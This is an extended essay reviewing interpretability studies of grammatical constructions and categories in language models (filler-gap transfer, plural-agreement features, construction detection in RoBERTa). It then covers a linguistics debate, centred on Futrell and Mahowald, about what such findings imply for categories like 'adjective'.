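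The importance of animacy fits poorly with a general rule, since the usual accounts of fillers and gaps do not mention it. At the filler, some of the effect may come from the difference between *who* and *what*, but the effect persists at the verb, three words later. Boguraev and colleagues compare it to the "lexical boost" in experiments with people, who reuse a sentence structure more readily when some of the words are the same.

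Two controls help to rule out other explanations. The first used pairs like *The boy that the man liked* and *The boys that the man liked*, which need *is* and *are*. Both phrases contain a gap, so a direction for gaps should not affect the choice of verb. The second used pairs like *Last night some man ran* and *Yesterday that boy liked*, where a full stop can follow *ran* but *liked* needs an object. A direction that only made full stops more likely should also work here. Transfer between the seven constructions was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every position. The second control is informative mainly at the verb, because the earlier words do not differ in any relevant way.

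### Frequency, similarity and relative clauses

Boguraev and colleagues also learned directions from one construction at a time to test which constructions transferred to which. They estimated how common each construction is from an English UD treebank of 16,622 sentences, which contained 504 relative clauses of the relevant kind, 308 embedded questions, 82 direct questions, 20 clefts, 6 pseudo-clefts and 6 topicalizations. Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer. More frequent ones tended to supply more, though this tendency was weaker. They conclude that frequent constructions occur often enough for the model to develop robust mechanisms for them, and that it processes rare constructions with the mechanisms of similar, more frequent ones.

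Relative clauses and topicalization did not fit this pattern. Relative clauses were the most frequent construction, but directions learned from them did not transfer widely. Topicalization was rare, yet little transferred to it from other constructions. Boguraev and colleagues explain both exceptions by similarity, comparing the constructions on four properties: the kind of filler, whether the auxiliary comes before the subject, what kind of phrase contains the construction, and whether the filler comes first for emphasis or because the grammar requires it. Constructions that shared more of these properties generally showed more transfer. Of the seven constructions, only relative clauses occur inside a noun phrase, and only topicalization has a filler that is a full phrase at the front, with no question word.

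With only seven constructions, it is hard to separate the effect of a property from the peculiarities of the one or two constructions that have it. The sentence templates could also matter. The base for relative clauses, *The boy and the man liked*, joins two nouns with *and*, unlike any other base. The word after the gap in relative clauses is *was* instead of a punctuation mark, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because pseudo-clefts also have *was* there and received strong transfer.

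Transfer was also limited in longer sentences such as *I know who the nurse said that the man liked*, where the gap is in a second clause. Directions learned from single-clause sentences worked as far as *nurse*, lost much of their effect at *said*, and partly recovered by *liked*. Nothing before *said* indicates a second clause, so the model presumably processes the first few words as if there were only one. The drop at *said* is evidence against a fully modular grammar, which would use the same mechanism in both clauses.

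### Noisy rules or fuzzy constructions?

Boguraev and colleagues offer two readings of these results. The first is that the model has captured the structure people use, but noisily, so transfer is imperfect and animacy interferes. The second is that the constructions are fuzzy in people too, and the model is right to treat them as partly alike. They do not think they can tell from their findings which reading is correct.

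The effect of animacy did not shrink as models grew, as it should have if animacy interfered only because small models are poor learners. Relative to the average score at the verb, it was 24% in the model with 1.4 billion parameters, 28% at 2.8 billion and 27% at 6.9 billion. This is weak evidence against the first reading, since all three models are small by current standards and learned from the same data. Testing people on the same seven constructions, to see whether processing one makes another easier to the same degree, would give better evidence.

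The results also fit more than one theory of grammar. A construction grammarian can say that questions and clefts inherit a common pattern from an abstract filler–gap construction, just as *what's this fly doing in my soup?* inherits its word order from other questions. Croft could add that the constructions share a function, since in each an earlier phrase supplies the object of the verb. Only the view that speakers store nothing more abstract than clusters of similar expressions cannot easily explain why a direction keeps 94% of its effect in a new construction.

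### Training on the amount of text a child hears

The Pythia models learned from far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, applied the same method to a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. It learned from about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by the age of 12. They compared direct questions, which are common in speech to children, with topicalization, which is almost absent from it. After the full training, the scores were as follows:

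| Direction learned from | Score on questions | Score on topicalization |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

A direction learned from topicalization was 74% as effective on questions as one learned from questions. In the reverse case, the figure was 63%. As in the larger models, transfer was stronger when animacy matched. The high score for directions both learned and tested on topicalization also suggests a shared mechanism. Learning a direction does not change the model, so whatever the direction relies on was already in the model, and the training data contained few topicalizations from which the model could have learned a separate mechanism.

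Desai and Nair do not report any test on sentences without gaps, so it is unclear how much of the transfer is specific to gaps. They acknowledge that punctuation could have affected the results. They also expected more transfer from the frequent construction than from the rare one, but found the reverse. The difference disappeared with further training, which makes the role of frequency less certain than the first study suggested.

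The effects emerged slowly, with scores of about 0.8 after 1 million words and 3 after 10 million, passing 8 only after about 50 million. Children seem to be sensitive to fillers and gaps at around 18 months, when they have heard far fewer words. Throughout training, effects were stronger within a construction than across constructions, a gap that would not appear if the learner had acquired one uniform rule.

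Experiments that retrain models have given less support to the idea that constructions share mechanisms. According to Desai and Nair, Katherine Howitt and colleagues added clefts or topicalizations to the training text of LSTMs, an older type of network, and found that this did not improve performance on other constructions. The different architecture may explain the result. A model could also represent two constructions similarly without extra examples of one improving its performance on the other.

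### One plural, several routes to the verb

The directions in these studies come from training on sentence pairs that the researchers chose. Sparse features do not, so interventions on them offer a partly independent test. Solinsky and Pakhomov changed the value of a single feature on the subject of a sentence and measured how the model's preference for singular or plural verbs shifted across 367 verbs. They took a plural sentence such as *the dogs in the park* and gave the feature the value it has in *the dog in the park*. Let $B_p$ be the preference for singular verbs in the plural sentence, $B_s$ the preference in the singular sentence, and $B_{p \to s}$ the preference after the change. The strength of the feature is

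$$\frac{B_{p \to s} - B_p}{B_s - B_p}$$

A strength of 0 means that the change had no effect, and 1 means that the plural sentence now gets the verbs of the singular one. If the preference is −2 for *dogs*, 2 for *dog* and 0 after the change, the strength is 0.5. The table gives the most important feature in each model for three kinds of sentence:

| Model | *the dogs in the park …* | *the dogs that the woman sees …* | *the man that the dogs …* |
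|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

In each model, one feature affected the verb whether a prepositional phrase, a relative clause or nothing separated it from its subject. The later layers therefore use the same feature in all three constructions. This is more informative than the feature's presence on the noun. That presence is expected, because these features describe the input embeddings, which do not depend on the rest of the sentence.

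Pythia-70m also had six or seven other plural features with a strength of at least 0.2 in each kind of sentence, while the larger models had at most two. This is unexpected, because the larger models also had larger dictionaries, and larger dictionaries tend to divide categories. The division of plural nouns into people, objects and so on may therefore be partly due to Pythia-70m's very small size. All the dictionaries in this comparison were designed to preserve broad features alongside narrow ones, so another design might give a different result.

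The routes from noun to verb varied more. When the subject came directly before its verb, Pythia-70m used some features that it did not use elsewhere. When other words intervened, part of the information passed through the word after the subject and then to the end of the clause. The two routes can interfere. In *the lawyers that the minister …*, the next verb should agree with *minister*, but the feature that carries the plural of *lawyers* through the clause favours a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed that feature in such sentences, the model's preference for singular verbs increased. The model combines a shared representation of plural nouns with mechanisms that depend on sentence structure.

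They also found that Pythia-70m had more features that marked plural nouns than features that affected the verb. Counting every feature that matches "plural" would therefore exaggerate how finely the model divides the category for agreement. Some of the extra features may serve other purposes, such as predicting which nouns come next.

### Number, gender and tense across languages

Brinkmann and colleagues also intervened on the sparse features that their probes for number, gender and tense relied on. Removing these features reduced the probes' accuracy to near chance across several languages, and changing them altered the grammar of the model's translations. The effect on translations is better evidence because it is a change in the model's own output, not in a probe the researchers trained.

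Even the small Pythia model shows some overlap. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that its main feature for producing plural verbs also favoured Portuguese *são* and French *sont* (both "are") and Italian *hanno* ("have"), although they had looked for it only in English sentences.

These results favor categories shared across languages over categories specific to each language. Shared meanings could still explain the results for number and tense. Gender is better evidence because the gender of words for objects is largely arbitrary, although a feature for feminine nouns could have started as a feature for words about women. The results also don't show that a word class such as "noun" works the same way in every construction, because they concern properties of words (number, gender and tense) and not word classes.

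### When an intervention finds too much

An intervention that is too flexible can appear to find structure that the model does not have. Suppose researchers replace the single direction $a$ with a complicated function that can turn the two activation vectors into any new vector. With enough training, the function could learn to detect *who* in the source and produce a vector that leads to a full stop. It might succeed even on a model that had never learned to connect fillers with gaps, as long as the activations recorded which words were present, because the function itself would contain the grammar.

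A single direction is far less flexible, because it can only shift the base along one line. But the direction is still trained for its effect on the output, and the researchers then report the best layer. Desai and Nair's early results provide a partial check, because the same procedure gave scores of only about 0.8 after 1 million words, when the model had learned very little grammar. The strong effects later in training therefore depend on something the model learned.

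An intervention can also reveal a mechanism that the model does not normally use. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs when they switched it on at the end of phrases like *the man that the dog sees*. Without intervention, the feature's value there depended on whether *dog* was singular or plural, but the next verb has to agree with *man*, so the model was not using the feature for that agreement. They recommend checking that a feature takes clearly different values in singular and plural contexts without intervention.

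Removing a single feature of another dictionary from part of the attention mechanism more than halved the effect of a plural subject on a feature for plural verbs in 11.04% of cases. Removing a random direction did so in 11.62% of cases. Without this random control, more than a hundred features would have looked important.

### Constructions in the model's predictions

Researchers can also change the input and leave the model's internal activity alone. Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, did this with RoBERTa, a model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. They compared sentences that look alike but belong to different constructions:

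- *It was so big that it fell over* (the size caused the fall)
- *I was so happy that I was freed* (being freed caused the happiness)
- *I was so certain that I saw you* (neither caused the other)

*Very* can replace *so* in the last two sentences but not in the first. If RoBERTa distinguishes the constructions, it should give *so* a higher probability in the first. A threshold of 0.78 on this probability sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly, after the researchers had corrected some labels. Shijia Zhou and colleagues had earlier used probes and prompts on larger models and concluded that the models did not reliably make this distinction. A probe's failure may thus reflect the limits of the probe more than those of the model.

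To find out which words influence each other, Rozner and colleagues compared the model's predictions for word $i$ when word $j$ was visible and when it was hidden:

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{JSD}\left(P^{\,i}_{\text{hide } i},\; P^{\,i}_{\text{hide } i \text{ and } j}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two sets of predictions are the same and grows as they become more different. In *I was so excited that I saw you that I told my mom*, *so* goes with the second *that*, which introduces the result. In all 31 test sentences with extra *that* clauses, *so* was linked most strongly to the *that* introducing the result.

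The method also worked for slots that take a class of words. In *the better your syntax, the more you can say*, the words after *the* have to be comparatives. The researchers hid 99 such words and looked at the predictions that made up 98% of the probability. In 98 of the 99 cases, at least 99% of these predictions were comparative adjectives or adverbs. This class includes some of UD's adjectives and some of its adverbs, as a construction-specific category might. But the same words appear in other constructions, such as *better than*, so the slot may draw on a general class of comparatives.

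Words can be linked by meaning rather than by a construction, as *hardware* and *hammer* are in a sentence about going to the hardware store to buy a hammer. A construction can also have only weak links between its words, as with the band name *Green Day*, which RoBERTa predicts poorly without a clue such as *band*. Rozner and colleagues conclude that these links are neither necessary nor sufficient for a construction, and they do not argue for construction grammar over its rivals.

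### Constructions that linguists do not recognise

Most such studies start from constructions that linguists already accept, so they cannot reveal distinctions that a model makes but people do not. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) looked for such distinctions. They collected 100 sentences for each of five clause types, including passives and double-object sentences. They then invented names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction", gave GPT-4 an example sentence, and asked it to pick three more instances from six sentences of the same clause type.

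Although the task had no right answer, GPT-4 grouped the sentences with 90% to 95% consistency across different names and examples. The groups made no grammatical sense to the researchers. For example, GPT-4 separated *all tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters* from *pressure for change is driven by the wish of women to choose their own fate*. It may have sorted by topic, style or some other property unrelated to grammar, so the result does not show that it had learned a false construction.

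In a second experiment, Dunn and Eida averaged the activations of Pythia-1.4b over each sentence, used an algorithm to divide each clause type into two clusters, and trained a classifier to tell the clusters apart. Its F1 was between 0.93 and 0.99, higher than for the real clause types. This result is much weaker than it looks, because the algorithm had already chosen clusters that were easy to separate in those activations, so a classifier with the same activations was almost bound to succeed.

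Their warning about confirmation bias still holds. A classifier that separates two groups of sentences does not show that the difference is grammatical, whether the groups reflect general categories or constructions. An intervention would better test an unfamiliar distinction. If shifting a sentence from one cluster to the other did not change the model's predictions about grammar, there would be little reason to call the clusters constructions.

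### General patterns first, or specific ones?

In usage-based accounts, children usually learn specific phrases first and abstract patterns later. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, found the opposite order in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They invented a language whose core sentences have one word from each of four classes, M, N, P and Q, always in that order. Each class has 40 words. P and Q are each divided into halves and then into quarters, and a word from one quarter of P can precede only words from the matching quarter of Q.

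In a model saved throughout training, the four large classes had emerged by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. The researchers then trained 100 more models and measured how much probability each gave to the correct class, half and quarter for the last word. The results followed the same order, and rearranging the first three classes made no difference.

That order is partly built into the measurement, because each quarter is part of a half and each half is part of a class, so a quarter's probability can never exceed its class's. If a model learned the quarters first, the three curves would rise together. The gap between the curves is stronger evidence. After 15,000 steps, one model's 40 most likely words were exactly the 40 words of Q, with the quarters mixed together, although only one quarter had ever followed that kind of string in training. The model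 generalised too widely at first and became more selective later.

This challenges the idea that any learner who relies on statistics must build categories item by item. But the invented language offered little to learn item by item, because it had no frequent phrases like *I'm kicking it* and every permitted combination of words was equally common. The models also had only one layer and activation vectors of four numbers, which may have forced them to start with coarse distinctions. Wang and colleagues accept that the result is not easy to extend to large language models. Desai and Nair studied a model trained on real English and found that effects within a construction remained stronger than transfer between constructions, so there was no sign that a general pattern came first.

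### A grammar with construction-specific categories

Van Eecke and Beuls describe a program that learns a large-scale grammar with construction-specific categories. Unlike a language model, it builds an explicit grammar from sentences annotated with their phrases and meanings. From *Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories*, it learns three constructions. One matches the verb *tell*, another matches a pattern with a subject, a verb and two objects, and the third supplies the meaning "pass along information". Each construction has its own category, and the program records which categories have combined and how often.

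The verbs that can fill the double-object pattern are thus a list with frequencies, not a general class. *Give* appears in the pattern 650 times, *tell* 128 times and *show* 62 times, while *explain* does not appear. This resembles Croft's network of links between words and slots. The program learned 40,688 constructions from about 154,000 sentences, and almost half of them occurred only once. On 1,000 new sentences, a grammar learned from the rest identified meanings and participants with an F1 of 0.76.

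The result shows that construction-specific categories can support a grammar with broad coverage, but it does not show that general categories are unnecessary. The annotated sentences already contain labels such as "verb" and "noun phrase", and the learned constructions use them. In the double-object pattern, the verb slot has a specific category, while the subject and object slots accept any noun phrase. A stronger test would be to remove the general labels and measure how much coverage remained.

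### What the evidence favours

Together, the results favour mechanisms that several constructions share but that remain sensitive to particular words and structures. The strongest evidence comes from the interventions on gaps and on plural nouns, which changed the models' predictions in more than one construction. This counts against a strictly separate mechanism for each construction, while the effects of animacy and clause structure count against a single uniform rule. The usage-based view with abstract constructions fits the results best, but they support it less because it allows so many outcomes. A general rule with some interference from particular words remains possible.

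There is less evidence about nouns, the category that started the dispute. Gaps are relations between positions, and plural is a property that only some nouns have, so neither experiment tests whether "noun" is one category in every slot. To test this with a similar intervention, researchers could use pairs like *the drink* and *they drink* to learn a direction that switches the model's predictions from those that suit a verb to those that suit a noun. They could then try the direction on pairs like *for work* and *to work*, where the noun follows a preposition instead of a determiner. If it worked as well there as a direction learned from those pairs, the model would have something close to a general category of nouns, even if the dictionary needed many sparse features to cover it.

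## From models to linguistic theory: what would follow for the categories

Researchers could run the same kind of test on adjectives, and a model could fail it. A language model might write fluent English but handle *tall* differently in *the tall woman* and *the woman is tall*. Every dictionary that researchers trained on it would have separate features for the two positions. A change to the model's activity that made it treat a word as an adjective before a noun would do nothing after *is*. Researchers would also have ruled out mistakes in the labels. Nobody seems to have reported such a model, but this hypothetical case shows what linguists could learn from one.

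What follows for the categories depends largely on how the model handles new words. A speaker who hears *the daxy woman* will probably accept *the woman is daxy*. If the model does not, it fails to capture a fact about English, and the missing category is part of that failure. The case is harder if the model does extend new words from one position to the other. Something in it must connect the two positions, but the connection might consist of thousands of small associations, with no single component that corresponds to "adjective". The "adjective model" below is of this second kind.

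### Three claims about one category

"English has a general category of adjectives" can mean at least three things, and the adjective model affects them differently:

| Claim | Meaning | What the adjective model could show |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The category helps to predict which English sentences are possible | Very little, because the sentences stay the same whatever happens inside a model |
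| Psychology | Speakers have the category in their minds | Something, if models and minds tend to solve the problem in similar ways |
| Necessity | No learner can master English without the category | That the claim is false, if the model really has mastered English |

The necessity claim is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. Models that have a general adjective category could never prove it, since the next model might work without one. Linguists more often defend a narrower version, that without such a category a child could not learn English from what children hear. A model without the category would refute this version only if it had learned from similar input.

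The main evidence for the descriptive claim is English itself. Linguists can check whether the words that come before nouns also follow *is*, as they did before language models existed. A model might still help by standing in for the language. Some researchers object that a model represents only the text it was trained on. *Modelling Language* (2024) replies that a language determines an "ultimate corpus" of all the texts people could produce in it, and that models generalise towards this larger set. If so, a model's predictions about unseen sentences are evidence about English. But the adjective model makes the predictions one would expect from a system with a general category. It differs only in its internal workings, which the descriptive claim is not about.

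The psychological claim is harder to assess. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes it as encouraging that models form abstractions similar to those of linguists, because this suggests that a proposed abstraction may be the "correct" one. If a match raises the probability that speakers have a category, a mismatch must lower it, at least slightly. The size of the decrease depends on how much models and speakers have in common.

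### Futrell and Mahowald's position

Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald started the fullest recent debate on these questions. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject both the view that models are irrelevant to linguistics and the view that they have made linguistic theory obsolete. The journal published their article with commentaries from other researchers, and they answered these in April 2026 in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*

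Half of Futrell and Mahowald's position is that the success of language models strengthens the case for usage-based theories with graded categories. Linguists had struggled to make such theories precise enough to produce or process sentences, and models are a working example of how to do it. Futrell and Mahowald cite a study of BERT by Isabel Papadimitriou and colleagues, who found that the model represents subjecthood as a matter of degree. Subjects of active transitive verbs, like *the dog* in *the dog chased the cat*, were the most subject-like, while subjects of passives and intransitive verbs were less so. Sorting them into "subject" and "not subject" would lose these differences.

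The other half of the argument is that linguistic categories can be real even if no mechanism corresponds to them. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called a regularity a real pattern if it supports prediction from a simple description. In one of his examples, aliens predict human behaviour by tracking every atom. They can foresee that a clump of atoms will move towards a coffee shop, but they don't know that the person wants coffee. Their predictions are perfect but extremely laborious, and the aliens miss what this trip has in common with every other trip for coffee. Wanting coffee is a real pattern because it makes such trips easy to predict.

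A numerical example that Futrell and Mahowald take from Stephen Wolfram shows the link with compression. The fraction 3227/555 equals 5.8144144144…, with 144 repeating forever. Anyone who notices the repetition can work out that the millionth decimal digit is 4 without calculating the ones before it. Likewise, a linguist who knows that the verb agrees with the subject can predict the verb's form in sentences nobody has written. A description of every connection in a neural network might predict the same forms, but it would be far longer.

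On this account, linguists could keep the category "adjective" despite the discovery of the adjective model. Suppose, as an invented example, that 950 of every 1,000 words that can come before a noun can also follow *is*. Someone who had heard *the daxy woman* could then predict with 95% confidence that *the woman is daxy* is also possible. Words like *entire* would be exceptions, but Futrell and Mahowald accept that such abstractions can have them. They could also cite the separate features for the two positions as an example of how a usage-based system works.

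### Do the two halves fit together?

In *You can't be neutral on a moving train*, Jeffrey Heinz and Jonathan Rawski (2026) call it incoherent to dismiss restrictive symbolic grammars as dogma while denying that one wants to eliminate grammatical structure. The real-patterns account raises a related problem. If the adjective model's lack of a general mechanism does not count against a general category, it is unclear why BERT's graded mechanism should count in favour of a graded category.

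The two halves are consistent if they concern different claims. BERT's graded subjects show that a system can learn a lot of grammar with graded representations. This is evidence that sharp categories aren't necessary, and it removes the old objection that usage-based theories could never work in practice. The real-patterns account is instead about description. In a reply that points in this direction, Futrell and Mahowald write that a connectionist of the 1980s, who modelled the mind with neural networks, could look at today's models and feel vindicated, whereas a generative linguist could not. They add that this does not prove one theory right and the other wrong.

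But their original article goes further and concludes that the success of models should move linguists away from insisting on discrete categories. This does not follow from graded mechanisms alone, as a commentary by Thomas McCoy helps to show. In *Not-So-Strange Love*, McCoy (2026) describes a neural network that he and his colleagues trained to favour the languages allowed by a formal theory of syllables. After training on many artificial languages of this kind, it could learn the syllable patterns of a new one from 100 examples, while a standard network needed 20,000. The theory draws a sharp line between possible and impossible languages, but the network could also learn the "impossible" ones, given far more data.

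A researcher who examined this network without knowing its history would find graded preferences and might conclude that the theory behind it was graded too. McCoy suggests that the network can be graded in its workings and discrete at a more abstract level of description. BERT's graded representation of subjects could likewise come from a discrete category in a noisy system. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *What ever happened to meaning?*, make a similar point about compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. They note that people say one statement is "far more true" than another, yet most philosophers and scientists do not treat truth itself as a matter of degree.

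McCoy's main conclusion is that models can implement both generative and usage-based theories, so their success does not favour either. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible. They think it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics if a learner with few built-in assumptions arrived at the structures generative linguists propose, but they think this still needs testing. On McCoy's view, a model with separate features for *tall* in its two positions might still have a single category at a more abstract level. Its ability to transfer new words between positions would be a reason to look for one.

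Some usage-based linguists also doubt that models support their theories as much as Futrell and Mahowald suggest. *No usage-based linguistics without language use* (Bunzeck, Zarrieß and colleagues, 2026) argues that people learn language by interacting with others, which models trained on text do not do. It cites a comparison between a computational model and children learning Finnish and Polish. The children heard "you" forms of verbs very often but mastered "I" forms earlier, while the model followed the frequencies and learned "you" forms first. Futrell and Mahowald largely accept the criticism and expect that models trained to communicate will narrow the gap. The adjective model's split between positions might then reflect how often words appear in each position, without showing how a child who wants to describe someone would learn *tall*.

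A mechanism in a model can still count against a real pattern indirectly, by giving linguists a hypothesis to test on speakers. Dennett's standard requires a pattern to make prediction easier than the alternatives do. The adjective model might lead linguists to suspect that speakers, too, accept new words more readily in the position where they first heard them. If they tested this and found that two narrower classes predicted speakers' judgements much better than "adjective" did, the general category would lose some of its value as a description.

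### Where the patterns are and how a model produces them

It is also unclear whether the real patterns are in the language or in the head. According to Futrell and Mahowald's reply, Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman raise this question and suggest that the account may reverse the usual relation between rules and patterns. A standard example of real patterns is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under a few simple rules. Shapes emerge and move across the grid, and an observer can predict them without applying the rules to every cell. There, simple rules underlie complex patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe language as having a simple theory on top of messy mechanisms.

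They answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although they may never have thought about it, so there is probably no particular brain state that corresponds to the belief. Attributing the belief to them still helps to predict what they will say if asked. This example shows that a pattern need not have a simple mechanism, but it does not settle where the pattern is. The adjective model is irrelevant if "adjective" is a pattern in English sentences, but if it is a pattern in how speakers behave, the model matters to the extent that it resembles speakers.

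In *Keeping it real*, Raphaël Millière (2026) argues that "real pattern" is too loose a standard, because many statistical regularities would meet it. Linguistic theories are usually more specific, he says, because they propose algorithms, the steps by which a system builds and transforms structures. He thinks research on models' internal workings can show more than the presence of real patterns, since researchers can use causal interventions to test whether a model follows a proposed algorithm.

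For the adjective model, they could compare two algorithms:

- **One category:** the model records whether a word is an adjective and uses this record in both positions.
- **Two categories:** the model keeps one record for words before nouns and another for words after *is*.

Both algorithms could generate *the tall woman* and *the woman is tall*. But if researchers give an unfamiliar word the internal state of a known adjective, that one change should make the word behave like an adjective in both positions only under the first algorithm. The behaviour in the hypothetical case fits the second, so Millière would probably conclude that the model does not use a general category. He would not conclude that people lack one, but he thinks such a difference can be a reason to reconsider what people do.

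Millière would guard against overly flexible interventions by allowing only fairly simple translations between network and algorithm and by requiring that an algorithm predict behaviour in new situations. Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for the method but expect less clear-cut results. They think linguists may have to accept answers that are matters of degree, because neither brains nor networks are likely to contain a component that implements a grammatical rule exactly.

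In *On the relationship between theoretical and empirical research in linguistics*, Luca Capone and Alessandro Lenci (2026) question whether linguists can learn about categories by examining how models work internally. They argue that researchers need to define a category before they can look for it. The finding that the adjective model has no general category depends on what the researchers counted as an adjective. Capone and Lenci also argue that linguistics should explain how people connect forms with meanings, whereas models learn from the distribution of forms and recover only as much meaning as it reveals. For example, *tall* attributes the same property to the woman in both sentences, and a child who sees a tall woman while hearing them has a reason to connect the two uses that a model trained only on text lacks.

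Capone and Lenci still want linguists to test their theories on models, as long as linguistic theory stays independent and developers train models more realistically. They would probably treat the split as an early result from an imperfect test. Futrell and Mahowald agree with them that language models are the most advanced product of distributional semantics, which studies meaning through the contexts words occur in. They see this as a success for usage-based linguistics, because distributional methods once seemed unable to handle complex sentence structure. Connecting form with meaning does not guarantee a general category. Croft also connects the two, but he would point out that *tall* modifies a noun in one sentence and is the predicate in the other.

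### From the model to the speaker

To draw conclusions about English speakers from the adjective model, we need some reason to expect them to be alike. Futrell and Mahowald rely on the Contravariance Principle, which they take from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has many solutions, so two systems that solve it may work in completely different ways. A hard problem with many constraints has few solutions, so different systems should arrive at similar ones. The main example is vision, where networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors in their early layers, much like those in animal visual systems. Learning a language is also hard, because the learner has to store many words, process sentences quickly and cope with new ones.

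How much a mismatch reveals about speakers depends on how far this principle applies. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that speakers have a general category of adjectives, and $L$ the finding that the model lacks one. With invented probabilities and even odds at the start, Bayes' theorem gives these results:

| How similar models and speakers are | $P(L \mid S)$ | $P(L \mid \text{not } S)$ | Belief in $S$ after the mismatch |
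|---|---|---|---|
| Very similar | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Slightly similar | 0.45 | 0.55 | 45% |
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |

Philip Resnik's view is close to the last row. In *Are language models models?*, he uses the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. He considers the claim that language models are models of the mind clearly untrue at the physical level, poorly motivated at the level of representations and steps, and problematic at the level of the problem. He recommends them as tools. On this view, a psychologist could use the adjective model to estimate how predictable *tall* is in each position, but its individual features would not be evidence about the categories in people's minds.

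Futrell and Mahowald quote two of Resnik's examples. In the first, aliens learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written, and Resnik sees no reason to expect their brains to work like ours. In the second, sharks find their prey by sensing electric fields and dolphins by listening for echoes, so the same problem can have different solutions. Resnik adds that language, unlike recognising objects, breaks down into very different subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald think psychologists have exaggerated these divisions, since people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning together. They also argue that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from sharks, including which of their assumptions about catching prey were wrong.

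The disagreement is partly about what counts as learning from a model. Dolphin scientists would learn from sharks that echoes are not necessary, but not that dolphins do without them. Similarly, the adjective model could refute the necessity claim without much affecting the psychological one. Futrell (2026) asks for little more than this in January slides that describe models as systems for comparison, not as proxies for models of human thought.

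It is difficult to measure how similar models are to speakers. Studies have used models' internal activity to predict activity in the brain's language areas. But *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that vision researchers already knew the order of processing stages in the brain and could check whether a network's layers matched it. The stages of language processing are less well understood, so there is no agreed way to tell a real correspondence from a superficial correlation. Until there is, choosing between the rows of the table is largely a matter of judgement.

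Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips accept that models are useful for studying how people process sentences, but they doubt that predictability can reveal the steps involved. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the levels of analysis*, compare current work with a theory from the 1960s that predicted the difficulty of a sentence from the number of grammatical transformations needed to derive it. Psychologists now regard that theory as a cautionary tale. The modern counterpart predicts the difficulty of each word from its surprisal:

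$$\text{surprisal} = -\log_2 P(\text{word} \mid \text{preceding words})$$

Suppose two models both give *tall* a probability of 1/8 after *the woman is*, but one has a general category of adjectives and the other has a separate category for each position. Both give the word a surprisal of 3 bits (surprisal is higher for less probable words) and predict the same reading difficulty, so reading times cannot show which model resembles people. Nair and Phillips would want experiments on how readers build each sentence step by step. Futrell and Mahowald agree that researchers should say which level they are explaining, though they see more evidence of convergence than Nair and Phillips do.

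### Has the model learned English at all?

The adjective model is evidence against the necessity claim only if it has learned English, and some critics deny that any current model has. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2026) argue that models analyse flat strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures that determine meaning. They add that children need very little input and that models, unlike people, learn "impossible" languages as easily as real ones.

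Futrell and Mahowald reply that training on strings does not limit a model to representing strings, just as learning from sound does not limit children to representing sound. Evidence from interventions supports them, since models use features for plural subjects across intervening clauses. Futrell and Mahowald also cite an experiment on impossible languages by Julie Kallini and colleagues, in which a model learned English faster than every scrambled version of it. But Bowers and Mitchell (2026), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, note that several of the scrambled versions were almost as easy to learn as English. These findings are compatible, so a model may have some of the preferences that guide human learners and lack others.

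Bolhuis and colleagues would conclude nothing about English from the adjective model. But if models are useless for linguistics, a model with a perfect general category of adjectives would not support generative grammar either.

Elliot Murphy and colleagues would be more likely to treat the split as another failure of the model. In *Machine yearning* (2026), Murphy, Morosi and colleagues argue that models capture statistical regularities in text but miss basic principles of grammar. In one of their examples, a model accepted *eight eighteen resigned seventeen this eight twenty-one any ten warning* as grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald question how much such tests can show, because a system may use grammar well and still be bad at answering questions about it. Gary Lupyan makes the same point about a five-year-old, who can speak fluently without being able to explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

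Murphy and colleagues also argue that neural networks can approximate almost any pattern, so their success with language reveals little about it. This objection applies less to a mismatch, because if the adjective model could have learned a general category and did not, there must be some reason. Futrell and Mahowald believe that large networks tend to learn simple solutions among the many they could learn. If a general category makes English simpler, the model should probably have learned it. Its absence would then be weak evidence that the category simplifies English less than linguists think, or that simplicity for a network differs from simplicity for a linguist.

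Lupyan (2025) argues in *Large language models have learned to use language* that it is unscientific to judge models by how well they fit one theory of language. He thinks that if a fluent model does not conform to a theory of syntax, this counts against the theory. He might say the same about general adjectives, but fluency alone would count only against the claim that learners need the category. The category could still describe English well and exist in speakers' minds.

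Fluency also varies between languages. Ármannsson, Nowenstein and Sigurðsson (2026) tested state-of-the-art models from 2024 on a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99% of the correct sentences and 0.3% of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Models have improved since then, but a model that fails like this cannot show that learners can do without a category, because it has not learned the pattern the category is supposed to explain.

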